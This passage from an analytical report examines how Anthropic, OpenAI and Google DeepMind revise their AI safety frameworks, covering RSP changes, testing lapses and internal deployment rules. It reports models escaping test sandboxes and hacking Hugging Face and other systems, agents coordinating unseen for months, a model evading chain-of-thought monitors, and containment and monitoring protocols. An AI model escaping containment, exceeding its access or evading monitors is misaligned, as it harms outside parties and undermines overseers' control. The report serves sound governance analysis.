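The claim that one company could not meet the requirements also depends largely on competition. The announcement's example, Security Level 5, is more demanding than the old policy's minimum, ASL-4 security. GovAI equates that minimum with Security Level 4, although Anthropic had warned that its threshold for dramatically faster AI research might need more. Karnofsky's argument is more relevant. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state attackers within about two years unless Anthropic paused, perhaps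 for years, or prioritized security so heavily that the effect was similar. But the old policy prescribed a pause if safeguards were not ready, so the obstacle to these safeguards was mostly that Anthropic would fall behind its competitors.

That leaves competition as the best-supported reason for abandoning the commitment. Anthropic named it in the policy, Kaplan named it to Time, and the new promises to delay depend on what rivals do. Even Karnofsky, who considered design flaws the main reason, thought slowing down for ASL-4 might be a good idea if the rest of the industry would reliably do the same. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not arisen, so it was worried mainly about future competition.

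Competition does not explain the whole revision. Anthropic took on reporting duties that its rivals did not share, including an account of dangerous models used only inside the company. The old escape clause also already let Anthropic keep up with careless rivals, so it did not need a revision for that. Karnofsky considered waiting until Anthropic needed the clause. He decided against it partly because the old safeguards and the new roadmap would have given staff two incompatible plans. He also feared that using the clause would teach other developers to scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

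The absence of regulation helps explain why Anthropic saw competition as a problem it could not solve, since a law could have required every developer to take the same precautions. It is less helpful in explaining why Anthropic gave up the commitment in February 2026, because American politics had turned towards competitiveness in 2025 and Karnofsky was already campaigning for the change by February 2025.

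The approach of the next thresholds better explains the timing. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years, and Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Karnofsky thought a change at the last possible moment would have looked worse, and that moment might have come fairly soon. Karnofsky and Anthropic were defending the revision, but they effectively admitted that Anthropic removed the rule before it could take effect.

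Other events that month look more suspicious than the evidence justifies. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic about two weeks before the revision. On 12 February the company announced a $30 billion funding round at a valuation of $380 billion. No public evidence shows that investors asked for the change, and Karnofsky had been working towards it for a year. Still, money cannot be ruled out as a motive. Karnofsky feared that declaring that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds could be extremely damaging to the company, and he said he wanted as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". One commenter objected that people were discussing the policy without mentioning that Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stood to gain from a sale of shares.

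Anthropic revised the policy during a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. On 24 February, the day of the revision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not accept Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and on the 27th Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Nothing beyond the date connects this dispute to RSP 3.0. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to lift restrictions on how it could use existing models, and ending the pause commitment lifted none of them. The new policy was also well advanced by the time of the meeting. Anthropic had set at least one of the policy's roadmap goals by 19 February, according to its archive of those goals.

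Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down on its own anyway. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, until January, and longer if Amodei was not satisfied with progress on safety. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

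The delay supports Karnofsky's point that a company can slow down without having promised to. It also shows that competition did not prevent every unilateral delay, even though Amodei considered six weeks a substantial concession when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought ASL-4 security might take. Anthropic was willing to give up some of its lead for a period it chose itself, whereas the old commitment could have made it give up the whole lead.

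Fear of falling behind best explains why Anthropic dropped the commitment, and the approach of the next thresholds best explains the timing. The record cannot show how much of that fear was about safety and how much was about money, because a company that falls behind loses influence over safety as well as sales. It also cannot fully separate the effect of competition from that of the lessons Karnofsky describes. He found the ASL-4 requirements unreasonable largely because Anthropic would have had to meet them alone, and nobody knows whether he would have thought them so badly designed if every developer had faced the same rules.

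## What do companies learn from running a framework?

Anthropic's staff never had to carry out the pause commitment, but they had been applying the RSP's testing rules since September 2023, so those rules better show what a company learns by using its framework. Anthropic had expected to learn from using it. The first RSP compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it", because staff would have to act on some provisions before anyone could specify the rest.

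Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published in May, describes parts of the policy as ambiguous and predicts that overly specific requirements will not last where research questions are still open. In October 2024, Anthropic issued RSP 2.0 and listed four occasions on which it had not followed the old version exactly.

### What the testers had to do

Under version 1.0, staff had to test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without later improvements in method. Staff also had to run the tests every three months, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools can make a model more capable without a new training run.

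The fourfold rule depended on a safety buffer. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the point where its tests gave a warning and the point where a model became dangerous. Suppose the tests give a warning at 100 units and the danger begins at 600. A model tested at 99 units passes, and its developers can train it up to 396 units before the next test. That test gives the warning while the model is still a third short of the danger point, so training can continue while staff finish their work. But if the danger begins at 300, the model may become dangerous before anyone tests it again, so the scheme was only safe if somebody knew how large the gap was.

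To test whether a model could act on its own, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert about two to eight hours. In one, the model had to build a simple worm that spread to poorly protected computers. In another, it had to retrain an open model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and a model that passed half the tasks would need the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and said they would almost certainly change.

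Staff also had to use the best elicitation techniques they knew of. Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, so that testing does not miss a skill that a determined attacker would find.

### The four shortfalls

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports the company's first review of how well it had followed its own rules. Anthropic gave the details on its policy page.

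**The shortfalls Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, and the rules that changed**

| Shortfall | Rule in version 1.0 | Rule in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of tests three days late | Tests every three months | Tests once six months of improvements have built up |
| Staff replaced the sample autonomy tasks without revising the policy | Five sample tasks, with no clear rule on how to change them | No set tasks; staff choose the tests and argue from all the evidence |
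| Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques | Best techniques known at the time | Techniques open to a realistic attacker, with some basic fine-tuning as a minimum |
| Staff had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer | Sixfold buffer | Informal forecasts of how far results will improve before the next round |

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded from them that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better way to track its compliance.

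The late tests show that the deadline was hurting the testing it was meant to protect. Staff used the extra three days to improve their elicitation, and Anthropic found more generally that the three-month cycle had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

The trouble with the autonomy tasks was unclear wording. Anthropic thought its new tasks measured the same level of ability better than the sample tasks did, but it conceded that the policy could be read as requiring a formal revision first. The doubt may have come from a clause that required a revision before training resumed if staff replaced a test that had proved overcautious. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic stopped prescribing tests, explaining that its most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. The new version also has the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decide how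 to read unintentionally ambiguous text, which the company then aims to clarify in the next update.

The elicitation lapse differs because the old rule was clear enough and staff had not fully followed it. Their tests did not use chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, or best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. Both were standard techniques. Anthropic responded by tracking such gaps. The minimum requirement in RSP 2.0 mentions neither technique, although staff must also consider what an attacker could achieve with "expert prompting".

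Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions for its buffer, and it admitted that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It kept the number as an aspiration and asked staff for informal forecasts. It also kept the fourfold testing interval, but without knowing the right buffer size, nobody could show that this interval was short enough.

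### Safeguards nobody had built yet

Version 1.0 was also specific about the ASL-3 safeguards, most of which did not exist in 2023. Anthropic expected world-class experts to spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic trying to get dangerous help from a model. It would keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days.

Anthropic changed its mind about specifying safeguards in advance once its teams began building them. In May 2024 it thought it more practical to state the goal, such as keeping out non-state attackers, and then have outside experts and the board check the result. RSP 2.0 followed that approach by describing what the safeguards must achieve without fixing the number of testing hours, the testers' level of access or the pass mark. Anthropic now calls lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid".

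Anthropic also gained some staffing figures from running its framework. In May 2024, about 8% of its employees worked on security or related areas, and it expected the share to grow. Five months later, it estimated that ASL-3 security would take roughly 5–10% of employees. The estimate was probably realistic, but the share in May was already within that range.

Experience does not explain every change of wording. Version 1.0 required that the experts fail to get information that "significantly enables" catastrophic misuse. Version 2.0 required that attackers be highly unlikely to consistently get information that "greatly increases" their ability to do catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools. The difficulty of fixing a test in advance is a good reason to drop the required hours, but not to change "significantly" to "greatly".

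### Corrections prompted by readers

Outsiders find some faults by reading the text. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic set its threshold for automated research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the output from researchers. Researchers' output might double well before progress did, so a model could cross the threshold much earlier under the second reading. On 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it meant progress in capabilities.

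RSP 2.0 had been clearer on this point because it measured progress by effective compute. Anthropic estimated that computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, and that better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold and improvements after training about 3-fold. The product is about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one year would be 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The third factor was an informal guess, so the result was less exact than it looked. But it was clearly not a measure of productivity, so the fault that readers found in 2026 came from the rewrite.

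They also wanted Anthropic to make clear that it could pause even when the policy did not require a pause. The company gave up nothing by saying so, since no rule had ever prevented it from pausing.

On its website, Anthropic called these two updates minor and said neither significantly changed the substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. Version 3.1 replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. It also added a second way to cross the threshold, by having models that could replace the whole research staff, which makes the threshold easier to reach. The requirement that automation be a plausible cause of any doubling, also added in this version, makes it harder to reach.

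The changelog also lists a change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback on risk reports, which the website note leaves out. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised comprehensive feedback from "separate internal reviewers". It now promises only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback, with no mention of separate reviewers, which slightly loosens the commitment.

Anthropic rewrote the same threshold in July, after discussion raised another problem. AI might greatly speed up research without raising the overall rate of progress, if other sources of progress were declining. The company decided that this would not meet the threshold, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

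### Learning or convenience?

When a company misses a deadline and then relaxes it, it may have learned that the deadline was bad, or it may just want an easier one. The size of the change is some evidence of which is true. Anthropic's tests were three days late, which a grace period of a week or two would have covered, but it doubled the interval between tests. In 2023 it had expected to test more often as models became more dangerous, perhaps at every doubling of effective compute.

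Even with the longer interval, the rule served much of its purpose. A fourfold jump in effective compute still required new tests, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a full assessment at any time. Staff lost an early look at improvements that build up between training runs. Anthropic's explanation is specific and plausible, and learning probably accounts for most of this change.

The correction to the autonomy tasks went much further beyond the fault. One sentence allowing staff to update the tasks would have removed the ambiguity, but Anthropic instead decided that the ability to do such tasks would no longer trigger the ASL-3 safeguards. That ability became a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would run more tests and aim to have ASL-3 security ready or nearly so. The company explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threat was, and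 that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. It may have been right, but this was a new opinion about danger, which staff would not have reached by finding the test hard to run. RSP 2.0 did add a threshold for models that automate AI research, but only a more capable model would cross it.

A critic objected to this change, among others, in the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. The critic complained that Anthropic had replaced set tests with the judgement of its leaders, who had strong reasons to release models. Another commenter replied that the old policy had not fully specified its tests either, and that the chief executive could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made for a model's safety. The critic withdrew both points but still thought the policy had become weaker, because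 passing half the tasks triggered a response under the old policy, whereas the new one relied on an internal judgement to trigger it.

The critic may have conceded too much. Version 1.0 gave the five tasks in detail, with instructions and pass marks, even if they were placeholders. Under that version, a low score on the tasks would have been enough. RSP 2.0 was more cautious because it required staff to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, but this rule was also easier to interpret loosely.

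Anthropic knew what it was giving up, because it had written in May 2024 that test results specified in advance, although they could be crude, "help avoid production pressures incentivizing the relaxation of standards". To its credit, it also described the general problems of ambiguity and excessive detail five months before it changed the rules. An internal team had raised the possibility of weak elicitation in the tests of Claude 3 Opus, and Anthropic had passed a summary to the US Department of Commerce. But it had mentioned the three-month tests without complaint, and outsiders did not learn that it had missed the deadline until the day it announced a longer one. The delay may not yet have happened in May, however.

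Learning has sometimes led to stricter rules. After its own review, Anthropic promised to have a third party check about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, though not whether the outcome was safe. Nobody had yet done such a check for an RSP. Anthropic also promised to investigate reported breaches and periodically publish information about them.

A later case is more persuasive because Anthropic took on extra work before a threshold required it. By the time it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models could automate entry-level research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. A company looking only for convenience would have relied on its own favourable judgement instead of committing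 to these reports.

Anthropic's list of lapses has no well-known counterpart at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. OpenAI did call its framework ambiguous, but it did so to defend its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Google DeepMind may have dropped its "2x" figure for AI research because the figure was as hard to measure as Anthropic's buffer, but the company admitted no fault. Both companies may have learned as much as Anthropic from using their frameworks, but without an account of what went wrong, outsiders cannot tell which of their revisions fixed problems.

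## Does new evidence of danger lead to changes?

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their abilities. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

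A second warning concerned a different model, Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of test results and expert advice. On 18 August, OpenAI said it would change its Preparedness Framework.

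No other case links evidence of danger to a planned revision so closely. OpenAI changed its practice within days but took much longer to revise the text.

### What OpenAI changed at once

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the break-in the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then decided for each piece of work whether it could safely resume.

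OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

OpenAI introduced the new monitoring rules in response to a model's escape. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and Constantin reports that it was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases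 to more powerful automated investigators. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for inference (running a model to produce answers or actions) on the models it covers. That is much less than a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power if most of its work falls outside the system. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. Experts told Fortune that the computing alone for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

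OpenAI delayed some of its work, which is more than a company would have had to do just to look careful. But it kept its customer products and much of its other research going, and only the company knows how much it lost from the delay.

After the break-in, OpenAI also created a new test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which the models had escaped and added tempting targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

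### Was it a reaction to the break-in?

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but said the incident had underscored the urgency of the work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company presented the safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards as models grow more capable.

OpenAI's chronology makes the break-in look more important than that. The company restricted its research clusters immediately afterwards, before it had the results on Astra. On 1 September, it wrote that it had paused certain training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training infrastructure. That timing is hard to explain unless the break-in prompted the pause.

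Astra explains some of what followed. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, even outside training and evaluations, and paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. The framework would have required stronger safeguards for a Critical model even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in probably started the repairs, and Astra then raised the standard they had to meet.

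### Why the text came last

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September under the existing framework, less than four weeks after its first warning about the model.

OpenAI had promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, which press reports described more strongly as "rewriting" it. OpenAI wanted the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment and to better fit the abilities of future models. Outside organisations would take part in the revision. By then, the status of the Preparedness team, which had maintained the framework, was also in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had written that OpenAI disbanded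 the team in July, but OpenAI denied this.

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines that call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI added that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". Its *Safety* news page listed nine posts from 7 October to 9 November, and none was a new Preparedness Framework. One announced an update to the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

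Almost twelve weeks after the announcement, OpenAI had released the model that prompted the revision and updated another policy document, but had not listed a new framework. Such a delay can be reasonable, because engineers have to build and test safeguards before anyone can write sensible rules about them, and consulting outsiders takes time. But the delay left outsiders with no published standard for checking Astra's safeguards. The April 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and left that specification for later.

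Before the break-in, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had already warned that models able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. But it required safeguards against misaligned models only for large-scale internal deployment, and the models escaped during an evaluation. This is one reason OpenAI now wants rules that cover training and internal use more fully. The evidence showed that the company had applied its precautions too narrowly and had misjudged a particular model, but it did not reveal an entirely new kind of danger.

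A good framework should be able to handle some strong evidence of danger without an amendment. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It did not issue a new framework and did not obviously need one, since the existing text already set out what a High model required.

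Anthropic did not revise its framework after a similar incident. In July it said that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. None of the changes in version 3.4 of the RSP, dated 8 July, dealt with containing models during tests, and Anthropic had issued no newer version by early December. In August the company said it did not need to slow down. It later delayed training its next model, but did not amend the RSP. Anthropic may have seen the incident as a mistake in setting up tests that its staff could fix without a new policy.

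### Opposite decisions on persuasion

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about the danger that AI models could manipulate people on a large scale. On 7 February, in an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) still listed persuasion among the risks its framework covered and said it was preparing a revision based on testing, expert feedback and emerging research. The revision it published on 15 April no longer included persuasion.

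The new version had five criteria for tracking a risk. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It must be "net new", meaning nobody could already cause it in the same way without frontier AI. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

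OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. The last two are the most likely, because propaganda is old, usually works gradually, and leaves people some time to respond. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would handle persuasion through its Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

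OpenAI's explanation for no longer tracking persuasion rests on a definition, and it cited no test showing that its models were less persuasive than it had feared. It also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks but, unlike persuasion, kept them in a group of research categories, for which it promised to develop better tests and a clearer account of the danger.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the Critical threshold in the first version of the framework, which concerned a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. With such a model, the distinction between slow and immediate harm would be much less comforting.

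Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this ability is reasonably likely to result in extra harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people.

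Google DeepMind called research on severe harm from manipulation "nascent", labelled its threshold exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. It recommended only fairly light security for models that reached the threshold, reasoning that the harm would develop more slowly than in other areas and that society could defend itself. OpenAI had made much the same point about society's role, but to justify leaving persuasion out of its framework.

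Better evidence came in March 2026, when *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reported nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI told to manipulate them, an AI without that instruction, or a comparison group without AI. They measured whether people changed their beliefs and then what they did, such as how they invested in a simulation or which dietary supplements they chose. The AI was least effective at manipulating people about health, and success in one area did not predict success in another. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

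Google DeepMind may have had some of these results before it set the threshold, but it published them six months afterwards. It has used the same evaluations to test its models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The April 2026 version of the framework, which came three weeks after King's post, still covered harmful manipulation, as frontierrisk notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Setting a threshold for a risk can also produce evidence about it, because a company that tracks a risk has a reason to build tests for it and run them on every major model. OpenAI's framework requires such tests only for tracked categories. By dropping persuasion from those categories, OpenAI made its routine testing less likely to produce a reason to restore it.

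OpenAI has since covered manipulation again in a separate document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and sets out no levels of ability like those it gives for cyberattacks. It still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. OpenAI returned to the subject to comply with the law, without changing its view of the evidence, so European rules may have influenced Google DeepMind's decision too.

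### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of the RSP, and listed the change in its August risk report. The test is now whether a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist, whereas in version 2.2 it was how far a model could raise the abilities of a team of entry-level PhD biologists.

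The older test is hard to apply without the kind of long laboratory trial that Anthropic had found inconclusive. The current test may be easier to apply because it concerns a scarce kind of expert, whose work testers can try to compare with a model's answers. However, nobody can safely test whether a team could build a new weapon with a model's help.

It is unclear which threshold a model would reach first. A model might match a leading specialist's advice and still leave an inexperienced team unable to do the laboratory work, or it might help such a team greatly without matching the best specialists. The wording is therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic had become more or less worried about these weapons. Although the revision concerns a dangerous ability, lessons from use explain it at least as well as new evidence of danger does.

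### The evidence that moves companies

Incidents have the most visible effect. When a model breaks into another company's systems, its developer cannot argue that the danger is theoretical, and someone outside the company knows what happened. After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly criticised how OpenAI had monitored its agents, saying that paying close attention to their logs was "101 of agent monitoring". Such pressure helps explain why OpenAI acted quickly, but Anthropic left its RSP unchanged, so an incident does not always lead to an amendment.

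A company's own test results have the most influence when its framework already attaches a consequence to them. OpenAI's Critical threshold gave it a reason to restrict work on Astra, and the company acted as soon as it could not rule out that the model had crossed that threshold. Without the threshold, OpenAI could more easily have treated the same scores as good news about a more useful product.

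OpenAI reacted less sharply to another finding about Astra. The company's monitors check a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, for signs of trouble. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it, and it could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to. OpenAI had just made this monitoring a larger part of its safeguards, but it released Astra while continuing to investigate. It pointed out that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when instructed to and that it broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. That is a reasonable defence of the release, but the finding makes Astra's perfect score on the test with tempting targets somewhat less reassuring.

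There is less evidence that outside research leads to changes. Google DeepMind's framework lists high-quality research among the things the company considers when reviewing it, and OpenAI has said that it takes feedback from academics. But in the cases of cyberattacks and manipulation, the companies mainly cited their own tests, research or incidents. Outside work may still have shaped what they looked for, but they rarely publish enough about their decisions for anyone to trace its influence.

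These response times start when a company notices a problem, which can make the company look faster than it was. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff said at a security conference on 5 August that the agents had been working together for months before the break-in, by means the company had not known about. OpenAI changed its practice days after it understood the danger, but the evidence had been building up for much longer.

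## Do new ways of using models force amendments?

A safety framework can go out of date when people start using models in ways its developer did not plan for, even if there has been no incident or alarming test result. Developers tie many of their checks to a particular event, such as a chatbot's public release. If a dangerous model does useful work without that event ever happening, the checks may not apply.

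A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) shows how such a gap can arise. It defined deployment as the ways of "releasing a technology for external impact" and development as the activities that enhance a technology. Neither definition covers an employee using an unreleased model to sort the company's email.

Some of OpenAI's commitments applied before release. It promised to test models during training, including whenever their effective compute more than doubled, and to stop developing any model that stayed at the Critical level despite its safeguards. For a model at the High level, it required better protection against theft and held back deployment, but it set no separate safety standard for using such a model inside the company.

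In April 2025, the second version changed how OpenAI dealt with four uses that differ from a public chatbot launch.

**OpenAI's rules for four uses of models**

| Use | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Outside the definition of deployment | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, if the model is High in cybersecurity |
| Selected partners only | Mentioned in brackets as a possible way to reduce risk | One of three kinds of argument that misuse safeguards are adequate |
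| Open release of weights | No specific rule | An example of a change that can require new tests |
| Agents that act for long periods | "Model autonomy" tracked, with four risk levels | Only self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication studied as research categories |

### Work inside the company

All three leading developers have amended their frameworks to cover internal deployment. OpenAI did so first, in April 2025, explaining that systems were becoming "increasingly agentic", meaning able to act on their own. It also extended its tests to significant agents that only its own staff would use, provided they were a substantial advance in ability.

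*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from that month, welcomes the attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the beta had covered in one sentence. But the post points out that only the cybersecurity threshold clearly triggers these safeguards. A model at the High level in AI self-improvement needs only better security, although OpenAI's own researchers are the most likely to use it for that purpose. The author also doubts the evidence OpenAI might accept, because a model that misbehaved rarely enough could pass every behavioural test.

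Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments in September 2025. Anthropic changed its practice before it amended its policy. It wrote a pilot risk report, based mainly on its situation in the summer of 2025, and showed the full text to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In February 2026, it prepared a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to comply with the RSP and planned to publish it shortly after the model's launch. RSP 3.0 then required Anthropic to publish risk reports on a regular schedule, even if it launches no new models.

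This matters for models that never go on sale. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has no plans to release it. The old RSP would have required tests of such a model, since its testing rules did not depend on a launch, but the new policy gave the public a way to learn about it.

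Internal use had become significant by then. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software. Anthropic's reports also cover how the company monitors this work. In February, it described automated monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, and checks on proposed software changes. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of the reports at first but now finds them valuable, provided that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

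### OpenAI's rules from training to release

OpenAI published a much fuller account of its rules on 18 November 2026, as a web page rather than a new version of the Preparedness Framework. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company reviews both the model and its safeguards before moving the model from research to internal deployment, and again before releasing it.

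OpenAI contains its models during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It says strict controls are needed at this stage because the models have not finished their safety training, researchers may run them on a larger scale than customers do (OpenAI used 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually.

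Staff then begin to use the model for ordinary work, for instance through an internal version of ChatGPT. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding sessions to see how it tends to behave. OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as for the public. The April 2025 framework required misuse safeguards only for external deployment.

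OpenAI tightened its research rules after the Hugging Face break-in, but its containment failed again on 20 September. An agent training on a search task found a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of somebody giving the order.

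These rules go well beyond the April 2025 framework but aren't part of it. Under that framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews any proposed change to the text, but OpenAI could drop the 35-second stop without changing the text. The web page is therefore good evidence of what the company was doing in November, but weaker evidence of what it will do next year.

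Some outsiders want firmer rules. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that risks are "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, since most outside tests have taken place before deployment and through external interfaces. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal waiting period, starting at ten days and possibly rising to 90, during which a developer could use a new model only for safety testing.

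### Release to selected partners

From April to June 2026, Anthropic let a few partners use its Mythos-class models for cyber defence, so the models were neither purely internal nor public. This arrangement was easier to fit into safety frameworks because developers had already thought of limited access as a safeguard.

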